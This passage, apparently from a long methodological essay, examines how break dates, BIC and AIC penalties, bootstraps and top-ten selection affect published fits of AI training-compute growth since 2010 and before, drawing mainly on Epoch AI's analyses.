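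Simulations by Chiu and colleagues suggest that this caution is justified. In one set, they generated 21 evenly spaced points from a curve with a true bend. By the formula above, the largest gap between that bend and a kink is 0.8, and the scatter was 0.65. That is a higher ratio of gap to scatter than for the ten-year bend in 2010, but the fits could still seldom rule out a kink. The same happened with real data on the collapse of a Canadian salmon population between 1980 and 2000. A sharp break in 1993, a bend from 1986 to 1998 and a bend across the entire record all fitted about equally well.

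The method can distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one when the data are cleaner or denser. Chiu and colleagues could confidently reject a kink in an experiment on water flowing down an incline, which had only 29 measurements but very little scatter. In *Therapeutic hypothermia*, Khan, Chiu and Dubin (2012) fitted bent cables to at least 127 body temperature readings from each of 38 rats after severe blood loss. They concluded that the change was gradual in about 39 per cent of the rats and abrupt in the rest. Training compute has only one history, with few records from its early part.

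When the data are this thin, the single best value of *w* can be misleading. In the statistical software manual *Significant Zero Crossings*, Sonderegger (2022) warns that bent-cable fits often have a long, flat ridge of almost equally good solutions instead of a clear peak. The software therefore tries every combination on a grid of dates and widths, 10,000 by default, and keeps all the results so that users can see how far the ridge extends. For training compute, such a ridge could include both a sharp break and a bend lasting many years. In such cases, Chiu and colleagues recommend looking for outside evidence, such as a known cause that changed abruptly. Without it, they regard separate regimes as "partitions of convenience".

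## How a break is dated and one curve preferred to another

### The search for a date

Economists worked out how to date breaks for series such as GDP, and analysts of training compute use the same basic method. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a lecture for economists, describes the search, which has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate date.
2. Fit the lines on either side of it by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.
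3. Do the same for every other admissible date.
4. Keep the date with the smallest sum.

Squaring gives outliers a lot of influence. A model three OOMs from the line adds as much to the sum as nine models that are one OOM away.

If the lines may jump at the break, moving the date within the gap between two consecutive releases does not change the fit, so each gap provides only one candidate date. Epoch AI requires at least ten models on each side of the break, which leaves 314 candidates for its 333 notable models. Hansen recommends excluding 15 per cent of the data at each end, which would be about 50 models per end.

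A minimum of ten models per segment may be too low. In at least one in twenty of Epoch's resamples of notable models, the kinked curve grew by more than 100,000× a year after the break, presumably because the last segment covered only a few months. But any minimum prevents the search from finding a very recent break. Hansen notes that the usual tests are weak near the end of a series, which is the most important part for forecasting.

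A plot of the sum of squared errors against the candidate break date shows how precisely the data identify when the break occurred. In Hansen's example of US GDP from 1960 to 2011, the best date for a break in the forecasting equation was the end of 1980, but many other dates fitted almost as well, which is consistent with a weak break or none. For a break in how much GDP fluctuated, the plot had a sharp V at the end of 1983, so the date was much clearer.

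### How precise the date is

Epoch estimates the uncertainty in the break date with a bootstrap. It searches for the best date in each of 1,000 resamples and reports the range that contains most of the results.

Bootstrapping may not give a valid confidence interval for the date of a break if compute jumps there. *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (2011) argues that the usual bootstraps, including resampling the data points, fail in this case. The estimated date depends heavily on the few points next to the jump, and each resample repeats some of these points and drops others.

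The precision of the date also depends on the shape of the break. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, show that the error in the date of a kink shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many models. For a jump of a given size, halving the error takes only twice as many. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* shows that if the true curve has a kink but the researcher also allows a jump to be safe, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many models.

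Different methods can give very different intervals for the date of the same break. For the 1980 break in GDP, one standard method gives a 90 per cent interval of 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate, 1980. Hansen recommends calculating both.

### What BIC charges for a parameter

BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, combines a curve's error with a charge for each parameter:

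BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln(n)

Here *n* is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared errors, *p* is the number of parameters, and ln is the natural logarithm. The curve with the lowest score is preferred. If two curves seemed equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a difference of 10 points corresponds to odds of roughly 150 to 1 in favor of the lower-scoring curve.

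With 333 models, BIC adds a penalty of ln(333), or 5.8 points, for each parameter. To offset that penalty, a parameter has to reduce the residual variance (RSS/n) by about 1.7 per cent, because e^(−5.8/333) is 0.983. A kink adds two parameters and has to reduce the variance by 3.4 per cent. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from before 2010, and in a sample of that size a single parameter has to reduce the variance by 14 per cent. BIC may therefore favour a simple curve for the early decades just because there are so few data.

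The other common score, AIC (the Akaike information criterion), adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter regardless of sample size. It is meant to find the candidate curve that best approximates the truth, even if the true curve is not among the candidates, whereas BIC is meant to identify the true curve among them.

### Why the best of many dates looks good

If a researcher has a reason, before looking at the data, to expect a break in 2012, an ordinary significance test can compare the errors of one line with those of separate lines before and after that year. If the growth rate never changed, the test statistic will exceed 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time.

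A researcher who searches hundreds of dates and tests the best one will, by chance, get a much larger statistic than one who tests a single date chosen in advance. Figures in Hansen's *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break* (2009) imply that the statistic for the best date averages about 6.1 when there is no break. An ordinary test would then report a break in roughly 40 per cent of histories that had none.

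The usual theory fails because, without a break, there is no true date to estimate. The lines on both sides are then identical, so every date gives the same curve. Robert Davies studied this problem in 1977 and 1987. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the results to linear models with an unknown amount of noise. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, developed tests that account for the search for a break date. Andrews (2003), a correction to that paper, gives more accurate thresholds, which are far higher than the ordinary ones.

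| Coefficients that may change | 5 per cent threshold, date known | Date searched, 15 per cent excluded at each end | Date searched, 5 per cent excluded at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.84 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| Two | 5.99 | 11.72 | 12.80 |

Epoch reports ordinary chi-squared tests and doesn't mention correcting for the search for break dates, although it seems to have counted an extra parameter for each break, which partly corrects for it. With thresholds that account for the search, both of its break curves for notable models would be significant at the 5 per cent level but not at 1 per cent. Its results for frontier models are strong enough that the correction would make no difference.

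These thresholds are only a guide for training compute, because Andrews assumed explanatory variables whose behaviour doesn't change over time, and here the explanatory variable is the date, which always rises. A safer method is to simulate many histories without a break, search each one in the same way, and count how often the best date's statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data. In the GDP example, a similar simulation raised the estimated probability of getting such a large statistic without a break from 0.008 to 0.106.

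Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists three major innovations of the previous fifteen years: tests for breaks at unknown dates, better estimates of those dates, and tests to distinguish a broken trend from a series in which shocks have permanent effects. Such a series can move away from its old path for years and look as if its trend had broken.

### How much a date should cost

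Nakajima and Ninomiya find that AIC should count the break date as one more parameter only for a kink. For a jump, the date should add 6 points to the AIC penalty, as much as three ordinary parameters. The search has more opportunities to fit noise with a jump, because moving it past a model switches that model from one line to the other, while moving a kink slightly hardly changes the curve.

Hansen (2009), using a different score, also concludes that a jump's date should carry an extra penalty. If two coefficients change and the search excludes 15 per cent of the data at each end, Hansen recommends a penalty for about four additional coefficients instead of two, so the date counts as about two ordinary parameters. Epoch's scores in effect penalise the date twice, which is close to Hansen's recommendation for a jump but too much for a kink, according to Nakajima and Ninomiya's result.

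Conclusions can depend on whether the fitted lines are allowed to meet at a break. Earlier researchers had described British COVID-19 infections with lines that jumped at each break. Nakajima and Ninomiya reanalysed the data, also allowing the lines to meet, and concluded that some of the jumps might not exist. Their penalties assume that there is a break at each date, so a separate test is still needed for whether growth changed at all.

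### Several breaks, or one smooth curve

The computation needed to search for several breaks at once grows quickly. There are about 6 million ways to place three breaks among 333 models. The method in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) avoids trying them all. There are only about 55,000 possible segments, so a computer can calculate the error for each one and then build the best division of a long period from the best divisions of shorter ones.

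This method works for jumps because it fits each segment's line independently. It can't handle lines that have to meet, according to the documentation of Estima, a statistical software company. For those, epidemiologists commonly use joinpoint regression.

Neither method can distinguish real eras from straight-line approximations to a curve. Suppose the growth rate of training compute rose steadily by 0.01 OOMs a year each year, from zero in 1955 to 0.7 OOMs a year in 2025. Compute would grow by 24.5 OOMs without any break. A straight line joining two points on this curve *L* years apart is too high by 0.01 × *L*²/8 OOMs in the middle. Lowering the line by half that amount halves the largest error, to 0.01 × *L*²/16 OOMs.

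One line over all seventy years is therefore wrong by up to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Two lines of 35 years each are wrong by at most 0.77, three equal lines by 0.34 and four by 0.19. The largest error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of lines, so each new line helps less than the one before. Choosing by BIC means adding lines until the next one would improve the fit by less than the penalty for its extra parameters.

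The next table shows how many connected lines would give the lowest BIC for this curve if the models are spread evenly over the seventy years. The calculation counts two parameters for each extra line and leaves out the noise that the lines would fit by chance.

| Number of models | Scatter of 0.5 OOMs | Scatter of 1 OOM | Scatter of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
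| 333 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With 100 models and a scatter of one order of magnitude, an analyst would report three eras even though the curve has none. The number of reported eras grows roughly as the fifth root of the sample size and falls as the noise increases. If there were real eras, the count would settle at the true number as the database grew.

Hansen's 2009 paper shows that when change is smooth, a search for one break still finds a particular date, the "pseudo-true" date that gives the best fit. A narrow interval around that date therefore doesn't show that growth changed abruptly. A real break shouldn't move when the analyst changes the starting year, but a pseudo-true date can. For the curve above, it would be 1990, the middle of the period, but if the sample began in 2010, it would be the middle of 2017.

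Hansen recommends averaging the fits with and without a break rather than choosing between them, with more weight on the break when the test statistic is larger. For one changing coefficient, averaging had a worst-case excess error of 5.3, against 17.6 for choosing one fit by a test. Both figures were almost unchanged when the true change was smooth, at 5.2 and 16.7. An average is less useful for dating eras, but it may give a better estimate of how much the growth rate changed.

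### Why top-ten samples are a problem

BIC and the ordinary bootstrap both assume that each model's distance from the trend is independent of the others. Frontier models violate this assumption because whether a model makes the top ten depends on the models before it. A very large training run raises the threshold for later models, and the sample excludes any model that falls below it.

The remaining models are closer together than models in the field as a whole, so the fit looks more precise than it is. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each further step, 100 models would contain about as much information about the average level as 33 independent ones. BIC would still treat all 100 as independent, and a large difference between two scores could be about three times too big.

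Selection can create a break. If the list starts from nothing in 2010, the first ten models qualify however small they are, while later ones must rank among the ten largest so far. The sample shifts from typical models to unusually large ones, so steady growth in the whole field would look very fast at first and slower afterwards. Starting the list with models from before 2010 reduces this problem, though it doesn't make the points independent.

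Economists have met similar difficulties. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the amount of noise varies. It recommends a "wild" bootstrap, which generates thresholds from simulated data with similar noise. *Break date estimation for models with deterministic structural change* (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013) studies how to date a break when the analyst doesn't know how strongly the errors are correlated. For frontier models, an analyst could also resample the whole database and reselect the top ten each time, so that the interval would at least include the effect of selection.

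### Tests for acceleration in short series

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes a direct test for faster-than-exponential growth in AI, based on the third derivative of a capability measure, which is the rate at which its acceleration changes. In simulations, the test detected 95 per cent of true cases when noise was low and 85 per cent when it was high, with false-alarm rates of 5 and 15 per cent. Orban didn't apply it to real data because there was no suitable series.

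The test also wouldn't settle the question for training compute, because a simple exponential has a positive third derivative at every date and so passes even though its doubling time never changes. Orban acknowledges that shrinking doubling times require a stronger condition. For compute, it's simpler to take logarithms and test whether the slope of log compute rises over time.

Different curves can also fit the same short series. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long they take human experts. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the same data and argues that they support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. But the early part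 of an S-curve is nearly exponential, so a good fit to that part can't show when growth will level off, or whether it will.

### Filling gaps and forecasting

Cross-validation tests a curve on models that the analyst left out of the fit. In the 10-fold version that Epoch uses, the analyst divides the models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine, and measures the error on the tenth, repeating this so that each group is the test group once. An overly flexible curve has larger errors on the test groups because it has fitted noise that doesn't recur in them.

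If the groups are random, however, the fit includes models released just before and just after most of the test models, so the test measures how well the curve fills gaps in the data. Two curves can do this equally well and still give very different predictions for 2030. Related models, such as two versions of AlphaGo, can also end up in different groups, so the test data aren't fully independent of the data used for the fit.

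A rolling forecast test would be closer to what a forecaster needs. For example, the analyst fits each curve to AI models released by the end of 2015 and predicts compute in 2017, then adds a year of data and predicts 2018, and so on. To avoid hindsight, the test should use compute estimates available at the time and leave out models that became notable only through later citations.

Epoch's 2024 analysis extended growth of 4× to 5× a year from a single starting point, GPT-3 in May 2020, and predicted 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model when GPT-4 came out. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Epoch had chosen those growth rates using data up to 2024, including GPT-4.

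Epoch also calculated that, before GPT-3, it would have found growth rates of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. These rates give a range of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. A forecast made then would have been right, but with a range about three times as wide as the first one.

A break that improves the fit may still make forecasts worse. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks*, show that forecasters should ignore small breaks, because estimating a separate trend from fewer data adds more error than it removes. Hansen says in his lecture that there is "no good theory" of how to forecast after breaks, though using only the data after the estimated break seems to work about as well as anything else.

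Even a rolling test would have little data. If the first five years after 2010 are used only to fit the curves, the next ten allow just five non-overlapping two-year forecasts. Five forecasts could be enough to reject a hyperbola that is about to reach infinity, but probably not to distinguish a kink from a gentle bend.

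## Fits to the years since 2010 and how far the break moves

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis contains the fullest published comparison of curves for the years since 2010. It covers models released up to May 2024 and tests a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential and a hyperbola against a simple exponential. The hyperbola is the only smoothly accelerating curve in the comparison, which doesn't include a log-quadratic or a double exponential.

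Epoch AI's later updates give new growth rates but use straight lines. For its newer fit to 428 notable models, for example, Epoch cites the 2024 appendix for the reasons to prefer a straight line, so the choice of curve still depends on the older comparison.

### All notable models

For the 333 notable models in the 2024 sample, none of the other curves clearly beats a simple exponential.

| Curve | BIC relative to simple exponential | Resamples in which it has the better BIC | Cross-validation error | Break date (interval) |
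|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 0 | – | 3.27 | – |
| Kinked exponential | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 | December 2018 (November 2013 to October 2023) |
| Discontinuous exponential | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 | December 2018 (April 2013 to October 2023) |
| Hyperbola | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 | – |

All three alternatives have a higher, and therefore worse, BIC than the simple exponential. Their cross-validation errors are within 1 per cent of the simple exponential's. The interval for the kink's date covers ten of the fourteen years in the sample, so the data hardly constrain the date.

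The bootstrap percentages overstate the evidence for the breaks. Each resample repeats some models and drops others, which creates new accidental patterns that a curve with a movable break can easily fit. For the discontinuous exponential, the BIC difference is +9.5 in the original data, which is above the whole interval from the resamples (−13.1 to +9.0). The evidence for a jump is therefore stronger in the resamples than in the original data.

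In the best-fitting kinked trend, growth speeds up to 5.6× a year. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models released before June 2020 grew by 3.2× a year (interval 2.7× to 3.8×), compared with 4.1× for the whole period to May 2024. The growth rate from the 2025 list is 4.7× a year. The estimated rate rises as the end date moves later, as one would expect if growth were accelerating.

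It could also come from changes in the database. In 2022, Epoch's researchers used 98 models and found growth of 4.4× a year up to early that year. The later database has more than three times as many models and gives a much lower rate for nearly the same years. The 2025 list may also contain large recent models that qualify as notable only because they were expensive. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't rule out acceleration among notable models.

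Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that growth across all models may well be smoother than growth among the largest ones, but that testing this would take a dataset that represents all models. Epoch's list of notable models isn't meant to represent all models.

### How much the penalty matters

The simple exponential's better score than the kink also depends on Epoch's penalty, which counts one parameter too many for each break. This can be inferred from the published BIC differences and p-values. Each parameter adds 5.81 points to the penalty, so if the kink has *p* extra parameters, its improvement in fit before the penalty is 5.81*p* − 6.23. The chi-squared test then converts this improvement into a p-value, again using *p*.

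- With two extra parameters, the improvement is 5.4 and the p-value is 0.068.
- With three, the improvement is 11.2 and the p-value is 0.0107.
- With four, the improvement is 17.0 and the p-value is 0.002.

Epoch AI reports a p-value of 0.0107, so it must have counted three extra parameters. By the same calculation, the discontinuous exponential has four extra parameters and a p-value of 0.0081, and the hyperbola has one and a p-value of 0.077. All three p-values match the published ones.

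By a plain count, the kink adds only two parameters to the simple exponential and the jump adds three. The next table removes the excess penalty and also scores the curves by AIC, using the penalties that Nakajima and Ninomiya derived for break dates. A negative number means the curve beats the simple exponential.

| Curve | Improvement in fit | BIC with Epoch's charges | BIC with a plain count | AIC |
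|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked exponential | 11.2 | +6.2 | +0.4 | −7.2 |
| Discontinuous exponential | 13.8 | +9.5 | +3.7 | −3.8 |
| Hyperbola | 3.1 | +2.7 | +2.7 | −1.1 |

With a plain count, the kink scores within 0.4 points of the simple exponential and better than the hyperbola. The odds favoring the simple exponential over the kink fall from about 23 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. With AIC, all three rivals beat the simple exponential, and the kink scores best.

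The ranking for notable models therefore depends on a choice about the penalty that few readers of the headline result would notice. The kink reduces the variance around the trend by only about 3 per cent.

### The slowdown at the frontier

The results for frontier models look much more decisive. A single line gives growth of 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, but both curves with a break fit far better, and growth slows at the break.

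Epoch AI ran the comparison with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but preferred to leave them out because most of their estimated compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

| Sample | Curve | BIC relative to simple exponential | Break date (interval) | Growth after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | Kinked | −20.9 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) | 4.2× |
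| Without the two AlphaGo systems | Discontinuous | −19.2 | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) | 4.8× |
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | Hyperbola | +39.1 | – | – |
| With them | Kinked | −37.9 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) | 3.3× |
| With them | Discontinuous | −44.2 | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) | 4.4× |
| With them | Hyperbola | +36.7 | – | – |

Epoch's preferred summary is the first row, a slowdown to 4.2× a year around 2018, with an interval of 3.6× to 4.9×. Penalizing the kink for two parameters instead of three would increase its lead over the simple exponential to about 25 points, so the extra penalty doesn't change which of the two ranks higher.

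The hyperbola's much worse fit is only weak evidence against acceleration, because a freely fitted hyperbola should do about as well as a straight line, whereas Epoch's leaves about 40 per cent more variance unexplained. The best-fitting kink is a slowdown, which is better evidence against smooth acceleration at the frontier, because it should have been a speed-up if growth had been accelerating since 2010.

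The size of the slowdown is less certain. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink fits better than the jump by only 1.7 points, or odds of about 2 to 1. The jump fit then gives recent growth of 4.8× a year, with an interval of 3.8× to 6.0× that includes the single line's 5.3×. The jump could also have happened almost any time from late 2014 to mid-2020.

The fits also don't test whether the slowdown was abrupt, because every curve that allows a slowdown places it at a single date. A log-quadratic that bends downwards, or a bent cable with a wide bend, might fit just as well, and under either curve growth at the frontier would have slowed gradually.

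Epoch AI labels its intervals inconsistently. The appendix says they cover 80 per cent of the resamples, but most of the table headings say 90 per cent. The main text labels the interval for the 2018 break as 80 per cent and the interval for growth after it as 90 per cent, though both come from the same table row. If 80 per cent is correct, a 90 per cent interval for recent frontier growth would be about 3.4× to 5.1× instead of 3.6× to 4.9×. This change is small compared with the effect of switching from a kink to a jump.

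### How strong the evidence for a slowdown is

Cross-validation supports the frontier slowdown much less strongly than BIC does. The published scores imply that the sample without the AlphaGo systems has about 96 models and that adding a kink reduces the variance around the trend by 30 per cent. On models left out of the fit, however, the kink lowers the error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The discontinuous exponential has an error of 0.54, slightly higher than that of a straight line.

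BIC and cross-validation conflict even more for the largest models from Google DeepMind, which Epoch analysed separately. A kink in January 2018 beats the simple exponential by 26 BIC points and beats a jump by 34. The kink appears to halve the variance within the sample, but its cross-validation error is 1.42, higher than the simple exponential's 1.37. Epoch therefore kept the simple exponential for DeepMind, with growth of 4.9× a year. It accepted the break for frontier models, where the kink slightly reduced the cross-validation error.

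Such large differences are hard to explain if the test groups were random, because a kink has too few parameters to overfit that badly. Perhaps each test group consisted of consecutive releases. Predicting the first and last groups would then require extrapolation, and a line fitted to only part of the record extrapolates less well.

Correlated errors also weaken the BIC result. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the 96 models contain about as much information as 32 independent ones. The kink's improvement in fit then shrinks from 34.6 to 11.5, and the penalty for its three extra parameters from 13.7 to 10.4, so its BIC lead falls from 20.9 points to about 1. The true correlation may be lower, but the slowdown isn't as certain as the p-value of about one in seven million suggests.

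### The AlphaGo systems

Including the two AlphaGo systems changes the recent growth rate to 3.3× a year if the curve has a kink. It also makes a curve with a jump the better fit, with a rate of 4.4×, almost the same as the 4.2× that Epoch AI recommends. In Epoch's table, the jump's BIC is 6.3 points lower than the kink's, but Epoch calls the kink the best fit for this case in its main text and quotes 3.3×.

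The two AlphaGo systems, both very large models from 2017, make growth before that date look faster and growth after it look slower. They also keep other models out of the top ten. The published scores imply about 91 frontier models with them and 96 without, so removing the two let in about seven others.

The reason for excluding them would also apply to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, both from late 2019, which learned to play games through reinforcement learning with huge numbers of simulated matches. Epoch kept these two, presumably because they were less extreme. They lie early in the period after the break, so they probably make recent growth look a little slower as well.

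Epoch AI has since lowered its estimates for the AlphaGo systems so much that the question hardly arises. *Tracking large-scale AI models* put AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times as much as any earlier model. Epoch's 2025 list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master. They would now rank fifth and tenth among the models released by then, and Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

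The revised list allows a rough check of the slowdown, using the average logarithm of compute for the ten largest models released by the end of each year. The table shows how fast that average grew from the end of 2013 to various dividing dates, and from those dates to the end of 2024.

| Dividing date (end of year) | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.8× | 4.2× |
| 2017 | 6.5× | 4.4× |
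| 2018 | 4.8× | 5.4× |
| 2019 | 6.0× | 4.2× |
| 2020 | 5.3× | 4.8× |

Four of the five dates give a slowdown, but the end of 2018 gives a speed-up. Only two new models entered the top ten in 2018, and the average grew by a factor of 1.4, compared with 18 in 2019. The ten largest models at the end of 2019 had all come out since the middle of September.

Such uneven growth makes any change hard to date. The fast growth before 2016 may also be partly due to the list starting in 2010. This check is cruder than a regression, but it shows no sign that the frontier growth rate rose steadily through the period.

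### Other definitions of the frontier

Lohn had found a similar slowdown in Epoch's data about half a year before Epoch did. The sample was limited to models that used at least 10 per cent of the previous record holder's compute. A kinked line fit better than a straight one by 32 BIC points, and the odds against the straight line were fifty million to one by AIC. The two figures are consistent with a penalty for two extra parameters and a sample of about forty models.

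Epoch AI notes that this rule is even more sensitive to a single large model than the top-ten rule. AlphaGo Zero's training compute was estimated at the time to be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If Lohn's sample included it, later models would have needed at least 2 × 10²² FLOP to qualify, and the current list has no such model until September 2019. The slower line after the break would start from an exceptional system, followed by a gap of almost two years.

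Lohn also pointed to the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Lohn concluded from the slowdown that nobody was likely to train a model large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s, and so far nobody has. The brief also suggested that diminishing returns were already discouraging companies from building larger models, but growth didn't slow much further. Epoch AI's rate for frontier language models was still 5× a year in November 2026.

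Frontier training compute has grown 3.7× a year since 2010 (3.4× to 4.0×) if frontier models are defined by Epoch's old threshold of 0.76 standard deviations, and 5.3× a year (4.9× to 5.7×) if they are defined by the top-ten rule. The rate for all notable models is 4.1×, so the frontier has grown faster than the field as a whole only under the top-ten rule. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which definition to use, because a bootstrap only resamples models under a fixed definition.

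The exact size of the top group matters much less. Epoch AI repeated the analysis for every size from five to twenty models. The growth rate stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× a year, and a discontinuous exponential beat the simple one in every resample, by 38 to 53 BIC points.

This is good evidence that a single straight line doesn't describe the frontier since 2010, at least in the 2024 data. But the test compares only those two curves and doesn't show how the break date or the recent growth rate changes with the size of the group. It also can't correct for a few systems whose compute was misestimated, since a very large model is in both the top five and the top twenty.

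### Language models

For language models, the fitted break comes about two years later. Epoch AI started this analysis in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, because it had compute estimates for only 21 earlier notable language models. From then until May 2024, compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year, more than twice the rate for all notable models.

A simple exponential fits this group best. The kink is 10.4 BIC points worse, the jump 12.1 and the hyperbola 10.5. The appendix gives the hyperbola a p-value of 0.02, which would mean it fitted significantly better than the exponential, but the BIC scores imply that it fitted worse. The test would give 0.02 if the sign of the difference were reversed, so the published value is probably a mistake.

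Growth among the ten largest language models at any time slowed to 5.0× a year after a kink that fits best in June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. The kinked curve fits better than the simple exponential by 14.9 points and reduces the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42, a much clearer improvement than for frontier models in general.

Fitting a jump instead of a kink on the same date improves the BIC by only 0.6 points and gives recent growth of 6.7× a year. Epoch chose 5× as its summary figure but said the evidence was also consistent with up to 7×.

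Epoch AI attributes the break to language models having started well below the frontier and grown quickly until they reached it. The figures for OpenAI's GPT series in Epoch's current list fit this description.

| Interval | Increase in compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) to GPT-2 (February 2019) | 106× | 730× |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 (May 2020) | 163× | 53× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 68× | 4.5× |
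| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 10× | 3.2× |

When GPT-1 came out, the largest model on the list had used about 480 times as much compute. GPT-3 used nearly three times as much as any earlier model. OpenAI could increase compute a hundredfold in eight months while it was catching up, but after GPT-3, any further increase required a larger training run than any before.

The June 2020 break is therefore mostly evidence about one part of the field. If language models moved from the middle of the range to the top, the average for all notable models would also have grown faster for a few years. This may explain why the kinked curve fitted to the full sample speeds up, even though growth at the frontier was slowing at about the same time.

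The starting date could exaggerate the slowdown among the largest language models, because small models from 2017 and 2018 could easily enter the top ten. The GPT series shows that language models did catch up, but it doesn't show how much of the fitted change this explains.

Epoch also estimated that training compute for the largest models has grown 5.3× a year at OpenAI since 2017, 4.9× at Google DeepMind since 2012 and 7.1× at Meta since 2015. OpenAI's rate is close to the industry-wide figure of 4× to 5×, but this is weak evidence that the two agree, because OpenAI's interval runs from 2.5× to 10.2×. For the flagship GPT models alone, the rate was 10.9×, with an interval of 4× to 63×.

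### Predicting the largest models

Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3 at its recommended rate of 4× to 5× a year and compared the results with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The table adds Grok 4, which came out more than a year after the analysis, and the wider range of projections given by the growth rates for models before GPT-3, 3.2× and 6.9× a year.

| Model | Predicted at 4× to 5× a year (FLOP) | Predicted at 3.2× to 6.9× a year (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
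|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 4 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

All three models fall within both ranges. But the range from the older rates widens to a factor of about 50 by the time of Grok 4, so a model would be unlikely to fall outside it.

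The models from 2025 are the fairest test of the narrower range, because Epoch AI chose the rates without data on them. In May 2024 the largest known model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from that model's release predicts 2.6 to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025 and 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ for July 2025. Epoch estimates 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, which xAI released that February, and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released that July. No known model exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra in the fourteen months before Grok 3.

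These forecasts support the recommended rate, but they don't settle whether growth slowed in 2018. Extrapolating from Gemini 1.0 Ultra at the kinked curve's 4.2× a year gives 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, while the single line's 5.3× gives 7.1 × 10²⁶. The slower rate comes closer to Grok 4's estimated compute, but the two predictions differ by a factor of only 1.4, which is less than the uncertainty in even Epoch's most confident compute estimates.

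## Fits to the whole record since 1950

A comparison that starts in 2010 leaves out the biggest change in the growth of training compute. At the end of its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI wrote that the much slower growth before 2010 suggests "the possibility of smoothly accelerating growth over time", but it left the question to future work. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of curves fitted to the whole record.

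The data for a fit to the whole record since 1950 are public, but other researchers also tend to start in 2010. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) analyses Epoch's notable models from 2010 onwards because that was the first year with figures for compute, training time and dataset size, though it calls the date arbitrary. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that frontier compute doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, and treats the growth as exponential.

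### The data before 2010

The early trend line that most people quote is based on 19 systems. Sevilla and colleagues estimate its slope at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.2. Over 58 years, total growth at the two ends of that interval differs by nearly six orders of magnitude. The paper gives the doubling time as 21.3 months in its main table, roughly 20 in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion.

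Epoch AI now lists 62 compute estimates for models from before 2010, but only three of them fall between 1967 and 1985. The estimates also vary widely, even within a single year. A perceptron from 1960 used about 100,000 times as much compute as ADALINE, another well-known network from that year.

Averaging the logarithms over several years removes some of this noise. The next table does this for Epoch's list, leaving out Theseus, the mechanical mouse of 1950, and the three models from the gap.

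| Years | Models | Average compute (FLOP) | Growth since previous row (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 1966 | 9 | 1 × 10⁷ | – |
| 1986 to 1989 | 10 | 1 × 10¹⁰ | 0.11 |
| 1990 to 1999 | 21 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.18 |
| 2000 to 2009 | 18 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.29 |

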